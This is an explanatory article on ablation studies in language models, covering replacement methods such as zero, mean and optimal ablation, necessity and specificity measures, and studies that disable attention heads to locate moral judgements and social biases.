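# Ablation studies: attributing a language model's social and moral outputs to its components and training data

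## What ablation is and what question it answers

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Researchers use the method on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out which parts of a model or its training data are responsible for a given behaviour. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is wrong to read a friend's private messages, and the model outputs "yes". The model consists of billions of numbers, and training on an enormous body of text set their values. Some of those numbers and some of that text presumably matter a good deal to this answer, and most hardly matter at all. To find out which ones matter, researchers remove some of them, ask the question again, and check whether the answer changes. An attribution is the resulting claim that a specific part of the model or body of data is responsible for a specific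 behaviour.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

Almost all current models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of one layer as a sum, which in words comes to this:

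> stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Attention heads move information between tokens. In "she took the money because he had offered it", a head can carry information about "took" forward to "offered", where later layers can combine the two. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, and its inner units are called neurons. Activations are the values these parts produce on a particular prompt, and weights are the fixed numbers used to compute them. A component is any part a researcher can remove separately, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

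Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks added. A researcher can remove one term from that sum and run the rest of the computation. Later layers then receive a different stream, so their contributions change as well.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example conversations or answers that people have rated. Some fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, which adds low-rank matrices. Adapters are convenient for ablation because researchers can switch them off.

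### Two meanings of "ablation study"

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the technical use of "ablation" to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing components from complex systems to learn what each contributed. In machine learning, the term now usually means a check on a method's design. The method's inventors remove one component, retrain without it, and report how much worse the result is.

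The other meaning comes from neuroscience. The researcher disables part of a trained network, much as an injury disables part of a brain. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied this practice to image-recognition networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains the inference behind it, which is that if damage to a region impairs a behaviour, the region helped produce that behaviour.

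The two kinds of study can give different results for the same network. DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images, lost only 3.9 percentage points of precision when it was trained without its encoder, the half that processes the image. Precision fell by 8.2 points when predictions were taken from the first block of the decoder, the half that outputs the objects, instead of the last block. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected attention in the decoder to be the most sensitive part. They tested this by setting random weights to zero in the finished network. Zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights cut the localisation score by 39 points and the classification score by 29, the largest losses they found, while the same damage to the decoder's self-attention did almost nothing. The two studies' scores are on different scales, but the ranking clearly changed. A likely explanation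 is that a network trained without a part learns to manage without it, which a finished network has no chance to do.

Researchers use a design ablation to test whether a model could do without something, and a lesion to test whether a particular model depends on it. To explain an existing model's moral answers, they need a lesion, at least when they want to remove a component. They cannot remove a document from a finished network, so they ablate training data by training the model again without some of it and comparing the two models.

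Lesion studies of language models show why the choice of measurement matters. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters and checked the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Symptoms appeared about equally often after damage to feed-forward blocks (59.4% of responses) and to attention (56.8%). But feed-forward damage produced vague, formulaic and off-topic text, whereas attention damage affected phonology and fluency more. A single figure for overall performance would have hidden this difference. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) showed that lesions can also be targeted, with a method for choosing which attention heads to disable that produced the intended type of aphasia in 54 of 66 settings across 11 models.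 The analogy with brains fits the method better than the anatomy, since Roll and colleagues found mixtures of symptoms largely unlike those of human patients.

### The effect of removing a part

Let *c* be a component, *x* a prompt, and *M* a score for the model's answer. The effect of removing *c* is the score of the intact model minus the score without *c*, averaged over a set of prompts:

> effect(*c*) = average over *x* of [ *M*(intact model, *x*) − *M*(model without *c*, *x*) ]

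Barez and colleagues use this definition. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the same difference with the sign reversed, because they score errors. To run the model "without *c*", the researcher has to replace the component's output with some value, such as zero or the output's average, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

In this example with invented numbers, a model rates four acts from −10 (very wrong) to +10 (very good), first intact and then with one attention head removed.

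| Act | Average human rating | Intact model | Without the head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a friend's private messages | −5 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Shoving a stranger in a queue | −7 | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Returning a lost wallet | +6 | +7 | +4 | +3 |
| Driving a neighbour to hospital | +7 | +8 | +4 | +4 |

The head's average effect is zero, even though removing it moved every rating by at least three points. The head pushes ratings away from the middle of the scale, and its effects on good and bad acts cancel in the average. Averaging the wrong acts and the good acts separately reveals the effect (−3.5 and +3.5). So does counting the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some threshold, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage; with a threshold of two points, it is 100%. The effect also shows up in the distance from the human ratings, which rises from 1 point to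 2.5 when the head is removed.

### Turning moral and social answers into scores

The formula depends entirely on the score *M*, and moral questions have no standard answer key. Common scores are ratings, political stance and verdicts in dilemmas.

Ratings of acts are the most direct measure. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had people and models rate 30 short scenarios from −4 to +4. On the original wordings, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.97 or higher. But a high correlation only means that the model puts acts in roughly the human order with roughly the human relative spacing, and its ratings can still be far from the human ones. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which model and human averages correlated almost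 perfectly, although the model's ratings differed from the human means on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. An ablation study that relies on correlation can therefore miss a large effect. In the invented example above, removing the head more than doubles the distance from human ratings but lowers the correlation only from 1.00 to 0.99.

For politics, the usual score is a position on a left–right scale. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass, a questionnaire that gives one economic and one social coordinate. The study averages these coordinates over 11 paraphrased prompts before and after an intervention on 256 attention heads, a quarter of those in Llama 3.1 8B. The coordinates moved towards the intended ideology. The study also counts refusals and irrelevant replies, because a model too damaged to answer the questionnaire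 can still appear to have shifted politically.

A model's answer to a dilemma is a choice rather than a rating. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) codes each verdict as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, puts the dilemma to the model once for every human judgement on record, and takes the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that accept the act. If 70% of people and 95% of the model's answers accept it, the gap is 0.25. This measure preserves human disagreement, which a single overall verdict would hide. If the researcher can see the model's raw output scores for each token (the logits), the difference between the scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" is a finer measure, because it registers shifts too small to change the answer. All of these measures also vary with the wording of the question, for reasons that may have nothing to do with morality.

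### Why removal says more than activity

An easier way to look for the moral parts of a model is to see which ones are active when the prompt is about morality. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains six probes, one for each category of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. It reports that models detect moral content broadly, but describes detection as "a low bar".

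A probe gives weak evidence about what causes a model's answer, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that later layers may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. For example, a neuron that is active on moral questions might be responding to the word "should".

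*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this point using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as the example. If activations in some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This is an association, and it would also hold if an earlier layer caused both the activations and the refusal. Ruling that out requires an intervention such as ablation, which changes the activations and leaves the rest of the computation alone, to see whether the refusal rate changes.

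Ablation still supports only fairly modest conclusions. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing a particular layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. Any drop in performance is also ambiguous. As Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama explain in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, the model may do worse because it lost information that the neuron supplied, or because the replacement value pushed it into a state unlike any that occurred in training.

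### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it alone produces the behaviour. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 completes syllogisms, tests necessity by ablating the attention heads it has identified and keeping everything else, and tests sufficiency by keeping those heads and ablating all the others.

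A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it. For example, given the sequence A B C A B, a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads can predict that C comes next. It does this with an "induction head", which finds the token that followed the earlier B. Ablating induction heads damages this kind of pattern-following, so they are necessary for it, but they are sufficient only in combination with a second kind of head. Barez and colleagues explain that an induction head can find C only because a head in the previous layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before.

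Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the intact model's score that is lost when a component is removed, and sufficiency as the share that remains when only that component is left working. These shares make sense only for a score with a meaningful zero, such as accuracy, and would be meaningless for an average of moral ratings that happens to lie near zero. They also recommend a comparison with random components of the same size, since removing almost any large enough part of a network will harm its performance. They report that a circuit (a set of connected components) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. A component that fails the necessity test may still contribute to the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recalls the old finding that networks degrade gracefully,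 losing performance little by little under damage, because they spread information over many units.

Specificity is the degree to which removing a part changes the target behaviour and leaves others unchanged. Brain lesions provide an example. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, typically respond normally to dilemmas about things like tax fraud. But when a dilemma involves seriously harming someone with one's own hands to save several others, they choose the harmful, utilitarian option more often than healthy people do. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, who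 approved of such options less often. Saying only that both lesions affect moral judgement would be true, but it would leave out which dilemmas are affected and that the two effects go in opposite directions.

Barez and colleagues measure specificity in models by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a head lowers agreement with human moral judgements by 30 points and arithmetic and grammar scores by 5 points each, specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. This figure depends on the choice of controls. A head that handles evaluation in general, including judgements of soups and films, would appear specific to morality if the only controls were arithmetic and grammar.

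### Where, from what training, and by what rule

Explanations of a model's moral behaviour often merge three questions: where in the network the model computes the behaviour, which training produced it, and which learned pattern the model uses to produce its answers. One such pattern is rating acts with bad side effects as more intentional.

In a study by Schröder and colleagues, people gave a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners an average rating of 2.6. When the item was reworded to say *rightfully* convicted prisoners, the average was −1.35. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave 3.86 and 3.81. On the original item alone, the model seems to share the human view that innocent people should go free. The reworded item suggests a cruder regularity, something like "campaigns to release prisoners are good". Ablation could in principle find the heads that produce the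 3.86, and retraining could find the training documents responsible for it, but neither finding would by itself show which regularity the model follows. A prompt on which the two regularities predict different answers, such as the reworded item, can distinguish them.

The pattern held across the 30 scenarios. After small rewordings that changed the meaning, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.99 to 0.53, and its ratings moved by an average of 0.42 points while people's moved by 2.20. Some of the new items are absurd, such as one about shutting an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people's ratings of them vary widely, so part of the fall may reflect human confusion. The models are also old by now. But in any model, matching scores are not enough to infer a matching regularity.

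Attributing an output to training data requires different evidence from attributing it to components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The most direct form of data attribution removes one training example, retrains the model and compares the results. Comparing stages of training gives a coarser answer, because it can show when a structure formed but not which text produced it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 14 base and fine-tuned models and concludes that their internal organisation of moral concepts emerges in pretraining and that later training selectively reorganises it.

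Some experiments control a model's training in order to find the components involved in a behavior. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes one version of a model toward left-wing views on a single topic and another toward right-wing views, then looks for neurons whose activations differ between the two. The experimenters know which training produced the difference because they did it themselves, and the neurons that differ are candidates for further study. They repeat this over six topics to separate general neurons, which show up every time, from topic-specific ones. We would expect to find a shared set of neurons if the model had learned something like an ideology rather than a separate opinion on each issue, but a shared tone of voice could produce the same pattern.

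Even a correct verdict on a new case does not always show which regularity a model follows. In the whistleblowing experiment of *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models broadly reproduced selected human patterns of judgement, but they portrayed the disclosures as more prosocial and less hostile than people did. In four of the five, competitive motives also affected judgements of the whistleblower's character less than they did in people. An ablation that scored only the final judgement would not distinguish a model that reached it as people do from one that reached it differently.

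## What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a component from a trained model means replacing its output with some other value, because later layers still perform the same arithmetic on whatever they receive. Deleting an attention head from the code has the same effect as setting its output to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) explains that this is because components write to the residual stream by addition. Holding a head at its average output likewise replaces it with a constant. Zero is therefore one replacement among several, and nothing in ordinary training makes later layers treat it as a sign that information is missing.

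### Five replacement values

Here *c(x)* is the component's output on a prompt *x*, and *a* is the value that replaces it. The five common methods differ in how they choose *a*. Mean and resample ablation need a reference set, a collection of prompts on which the researcher records the component's normal outputs.

| Method | Replacement *a* |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of *c(x′)* over all prompts *x′* in the reference set |
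| Resample | *c(x′)* for one prompt *x′*, drawn at random from the reference set |
| Counterfactual | *c(x\*)*, where *x\** is an edited version of *x* |
| Optimal | the constant *a* that minimises the average over *x* of *L*(output with *a*, intact output) |

*L* is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the mean and gradually improve it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

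Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on an edited version of that prompt. For example, "she returned the wallet" might become "she kept the wallet". Because the two prompts share most of their words, the replacement still carries some information about the original. In the other four methods the replacement carries none, and Li and Janson call those methods total ablations. The names vary, however, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses "resample ablation" for the method with paired prompts.

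### A worked example

Suppose a component writes 9 for bad acts and 11 for good acts, and the model's rating is that number minus 10. The intact model then rates bad acts −1 and good acts +1. With equal numbers of each, the five methods give these results:

| Method | Replacement | Rating of bad acts | Rating of good acts | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 | 101 |
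| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual (opposite act) | 11 or 9 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| Optimal (squared loss) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation moves bad acts by 9 points and good acts by 11, and the average of 81 and 121 is 101. Mean ablation moves each rating by one point. Both methods remove the same information, namely whether the act was good or bad. For any total ablation in this example, the change splits into two parts:

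> mean squared change = variance of *c* + average of (*a* − mean of *c*)²

The variance is 1, and it measures the lost information. The second part depends only on the distance between the replacement and the component's usual output. It is 100 for zero ablation and 0 for mean ablation, so only mean ablation isolates the lost information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, similarly splits a real head's output into a reference average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

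A researcher who used only zero ablation here might conclude that the component keeps the model from condemning everything. In a sense it does, because the rest of the model subtracts 10 from the component's output. But replacing that output with a constant 10 would prevent the blanket condemnation equally well, even though a constant carries no information about the act being judged.

Counterfactual ablation has a larger effect than mean ablation because it supplies the wrong answer instead of no answer, which flips every rating.

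### When the mean is the wrong constant

Optimal and mean ablation agree in this example because the rating rises linearly with the component's output and the loss is the squared difference. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under those two conditions, provided the slope does not vary with the component's output. Transformers contain many thresholds and other nonlinearities, so the two methods generally differ.

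A second invented component writes 10 for serious crimes, which make up a tenth of the prompts, and 0 for everything else. A later layer rates an act −10 if it reads a value above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The component's average output is 1, a value it never writes. Mean ablation therefore makes the model condemn every act, and the mean squared change in the rating is 90. Replacing the output with 0 makes the model miss the crimes but rate everything else correctly, for a mean squared change of 10. No other constant does better, so 80 of the 90 under mean ablation comes from using the mean as the replacement.

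### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

Li and Janson call the loss of the information a component supplied "deletion", and the harm a replacement does by inserting false information "spoofing". Spoofing may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one. The false information may also conflict with what the remaining components supply, putting later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

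A classifier with two possible inputs illustrates the difference between losing a component's information and receiving the wrong information. The classifier relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead supplies its value for the other input, the classifier loses the same information but also becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

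Harm from such unfamiliar states is usually called off-distribution damage, and because of it, a large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the component supplied important information. García-Carrasco and colleagues met this problem when they cut GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, down to the parts it needs for single tasks. On completing three-letter acronyms, zero ablation let them remove at most about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they could remove 33% and keep perfect accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and all the feed-forward blocks, or remove 66% and keep 83.6% accuracy. They think zeroing a part is more likely to disturb the parts after it, which makes more of the model look necessary than is.

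As Li and Janson observe, the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one of them, so almost any intervention produces a combination of values that never occurred in training. Requiring an ablated model to stay within states seen in training would therefore be too strict. The new combination is a problem only if later layers treat it as meaningful. One could train a model with random parts switched off, so that later layers learn to treat zero as "no information", but this would produce a different model from the one under study, and probably one that spreads each function over more components.

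Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. This has the smallest effect of any total ablation, which is any replacement of the output with a value that does not depend on the prompt. If that value is random, the expected loss is an average of the losses for the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Since every total ablation deletes the same information, any effect beyond that minimum must come from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later components.

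Even an optimised constant may cause some spoofing, because there may be no value that later layers treat as neutral. Li and Janson concede that it might also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms. I am less sure, because redundancy is common in transformers, as Pochinkov and colleagues note, even in those trained without dropout.

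### Comparisons on language models

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation. If their argument is right, at least two thirds of the effect that the older methods measured for a typical component was spoofing.

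Optimal ablation gives the smallest effect by construction, so these percentages show the size of the gap but cannot by themselves show that the method ranks components correctly. To test the rankings, Li and Janson compared each one with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which used prompts edited to contain different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is not a gold standard, but it is a reasonable check on this task because the edited prompts otherwise match the originals word for word.

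Pochinkov and colleagues asked a more practical question, which was how much general performance each method destroys. They switched off randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right, using 100,000 tokens of varied text. Alongside the standard methods they tried "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. In the invented crime detector above, that value would be 0, the best constant. With half the neurons ablated, the results for two language models were:

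| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resample (three versions) | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, and on OPT the difference between mean and zero was well within the variation between runs. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute this to most of the neurons having outputs centred on zero. Resampling did far worse, but their version took its values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than taking them from another prompt of the same kind. The ranking also depended on the model. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero ablation beat peak ablation once 90% of the neurons had been removed (11.2% against 6.4%).

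### Whether conclusions survive a change of method

More recent studies often repeat their main ablation with a second replacement value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost on grammar tests under zero and mean ablation. The losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in most of the models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations have average activations very close to zero, so the two methods insert almost the same number. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero, as in the 9-and-11 example. Much of the early work on ablation used GPT-2, so the choice between zero and the mean may matter less in many newer models than that work suggests.

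Li and Subramani also found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results. They ablated sets of components in five models of two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. Both methods led to the same conclusions about which sets mattered. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. The difference was smaller than the variation between samples.

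Moral questions appear in a check by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They looked for the neurons that matter most to each of 46 tasks, nine of them social, and two of those nine ask whether an act is moral or socially appropriate. They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the neurons for one social task affected other social tasks more than non-social ones under every method:

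| Replacement | Accuracy lost on other social tasks | Accuracy lost on non-social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Mean | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Zero | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

The pattern holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Han and colleagues expected the counterfactual figure to be the largest because the replacement pushes the model towards the opposite answer. One of their moral pairs contrasts someone who lets a colleague take the blame with someone who refuses to lie for a friend, and the two descriptions share almost no words. Li and Janson warn that counterfactual values inject conflicting information when the prompts do not match token by token, so some of the 5.6 points may be spoofing. Even inserting "not" shifts every later word by one position, which is a problem for moral prompts because a negation often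 decides the verdict.

The choice of replacement can change a study's conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether five small models use different connections for rare and common tokens when copying a sequence. Under resample ablation, connections found with tokens of a given frequency helped more on tokens of that frequency. The advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy and was statistically significant in every model. Under zero ablation, it shrank to 1.2 points or less and changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the advantage.

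Their evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. Zero ablation left the three larger models close to chance, with little room for an advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those same models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but too variable to reach significance. It is safer to conclude that one replacement method cannot establish an effect of this size.

Many studies still use only one replacement method. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) relies on zero ablation and acknowledges that its main contrast, between ordinary models and models that route each token to a few specialised blocks, could reverse under another method. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's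 whole output.

### What to average over

Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Suppose the component in the worked example writes 9 for bad acts, 11 for good acts and 0 for text unrelated to morality. Its output on a moral prompt then encodes both that the topic is moral and whether the act is good or bad.

Averaging over an even mix of moral prompts gives 10. This removes the difference between good and bad acts but keeps the signal that the topic is moral. Averaging over general text, where perhaps one passage in a hundred is about morality, gives 0.1. Every act then gets a rating of −9.9, and the mean squared change is 99, almost as large as under zero ablation, because the general average removes both the difference between good and bad acts and the signal that the topic is moral.

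A lopsided reference set causes a subtler problem. If it contains only bad acts, the average is 9, so ratings of bad acts do not change and ratings of good acts fall by two points. The component would then seem to matter only for good acts. Published reference sets are often selective, sometimes for good reasons. The study of syntactic agreement averages over grammatical sentences only, and *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training text, uses averages from the source language.

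Li and Janson take a separate average at each token position, so if every prompt begins "Is it wrong to", the averages at those positions preserve the wording of the question. They pool the later positions because only the longest prompts reach them. If only one prompt reached a position, the average there would be that prompt's own value, and the ablation would remove nothing.

To test whether a head distinguishes right from wrong, a researcher should replace the head's output with its average over moral prompts that include a balance of good and bad acts. To test whether the head also signals that the topic is moral, the researcher can repeat the ablation with an average over general text and compare the two effects. The comparison gives only a rough estimate of that signal, because some of the extra effect may come from the mismatch between the ablated head, which now signals an ordinary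 topic, and the other components, which still signal a moral one.

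## Disabling neurons and attention heads

Most attempts to find the neurons or attention heads behind a social or moral answer follow the same procedure:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "women are emotional" and "men are emotional".
2. Score every neuron or head by how much it seems to contribute to the difference.
3. Take the highest-scoring few.
4. Disable them, using one of the replacement values described above.
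5. Measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
6. Disable the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind and size, and compare.

Researchers often leave out a comparison with randomly chosen components, and many studies of values turn the chosen neurons up instead of off. Both choices limit the conclusions researchers can draw.

Fresh prompts matter because a model has so many neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000. Suppose none of them had anything to do with morality, and each was equally likely to respond more strongly to the moral or the immoral sentence in a pair. With 50 pairs, about 10% of the neurons, or 46,000, would still respond more strongly to the moral sentence at least 30 times, but this pattern would disappear on new pairs.

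The most direct way to score a component is to disable it alone and record the change. That takes one run per component, which is feasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small but expensive for 459,000 neurons. A gradient is cheaper. The researcher attaches a multiplier *m* to each head's output, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is off, and calculates how fast the bias score *B* changes as *m* moves away from 1:

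> estimated change in *B* when head *h* is removed = −∂*B*/∂*m*ₕ, at *m*ₕ = 1

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head at once. The estimate assumes that the bias changes linearly as *m* falls from 1 to 0, which may not be true in a nonlinear network. The minus sign is there because removing a head decreases *m*. If the gradient is positive, removing the head should lower the bias, so the gradient can serve as the head's score.

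Researchers usually score a neuron by how often it is active on each kind of prompt, or by the direction in which its output pushes the residual stream. Neither score measures the neuron's effect on the answer, so the causal claim depends entirely on the intervention that follows.

### Biased heads and random heads

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran the full comparison in *Bias A-head?* on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. Their bias score measures whether stereotypically female words, such as "emotional", lie closer to words for women in the model's representations than stereotypically male words do. Zero means no difference. They used gradients to score the model's 144 attention heads, then disabled different sets of them. A higher figure in the last column means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

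| Heads disabled | Bias score | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 highest-scoring | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 lowest-scoring | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Disabling three random heads left the bias score almost unchanged, so the drop to 1.21 is not a general effect of removing three heads from BERT. The larger sets are even more informative, because disabling the 45 "biased" heads did nearly the same damage to language modelling as disabling 45 random ones, but lowered bias where the random set raised it. Still, about 90% of the bias score remained after all 45 "biased" heads were disabled, so they contribute to the bias, but most of it does not depend on them.

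Yang, Duan and colleagues used the same bias score to choose the heads and to test them, so they repeated the test with a different measure, based on the probabilities BERT gives to "she" and "he". Disabling the top 20 heads cut the bias linking men with maths and women with the arts from 1.23 to 0.71, but barely changed the bias linking men with careers and women with family (1.39 to 1.38). Disabling all 45 raised the career bias to 1.57. They did not disable random heads for comparison in this second test.

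The random rows in the table also give a single figure each, with no spread. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads out of 144, and some of those sets would lower the bias by luck. It would be better to draw many random sets and calculate how often they do as well as the selected one:

> *p* = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of random sets)

If 4 of 999 random sets match the selected heads, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

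For neurons, the random sets should also match the selected ones in layer and typical output size. A method that selects on activity will tend to pick neurons with large outputs, and disabling 50 of those will probably do more damage than disabling 50 nearly inactive ones, regardless of what role either group plays in the model.

### Heads that affect several biases

According to *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Vig and colleagues found in 2020, before the BERT study, that only a few of GPT-2's heads had a large effect on gender bias. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues then asked whether the same heads matter for different biases in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023).

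The researchers prompted models with sentences about different social groups and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of each continuation. They defined bias as the sum of the differences between each group's toxicity score and the average across groups. If continuations about two groups score 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. They removed each attention head in turn, scored it on a fifth of the prompts, and kept the other prompts for testing.

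In GPT-2, head 136 was among the most harmful 20% of heads for all five biases studied: gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and nationality. Head 133 was among them for four of the five. Some of this overlap could be chance. If the five lists were unrelated and each contained a fifth of the 144 heads, about one head on average would appear on at least four lists, though there would be only about a 5% chance of any head appearing on all five.

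The correlations are better evidence. A head's effects on the different biases were positively correlated, except for religion, and removing heads chosen for gender bias also reduced bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation in three small models. These heads might carry something common to many stereotypes, or they might make the model more toxic about everyone. If removing them halved toxicity for every group, the two groups above would score 0.3 and 0.4, and the bias would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without any change in how the model distinguishes between them. Reporting average toxicity next to the gaps would help separate these explanations.

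Before removing any heads, Zayed and colleagues set aside those most important for language modelling, which were 30% of the total in five of their six models. They then removed the most biased of the rest. Gender bias fell by between 8% (Llama 2) and 39.5% (a small GPT-Neo model). Removing random heads instead often wrecked the model, but the random sets could include heads that their method protected. A fairer control would draw only from the unprotected heads, and might show that removing almost any of them makes a model somewhat less biased. Zayed and colleagues also warn that the effect of removing several heads at once is not the sum of their individual effects. One reason is that other heads can compensate for a loss.

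### Disabling the connections that carry a bias

A head usually sends its output to many later components, and only some of those connections may matter for bias. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) therefore disabled edges, the connections between components, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2.

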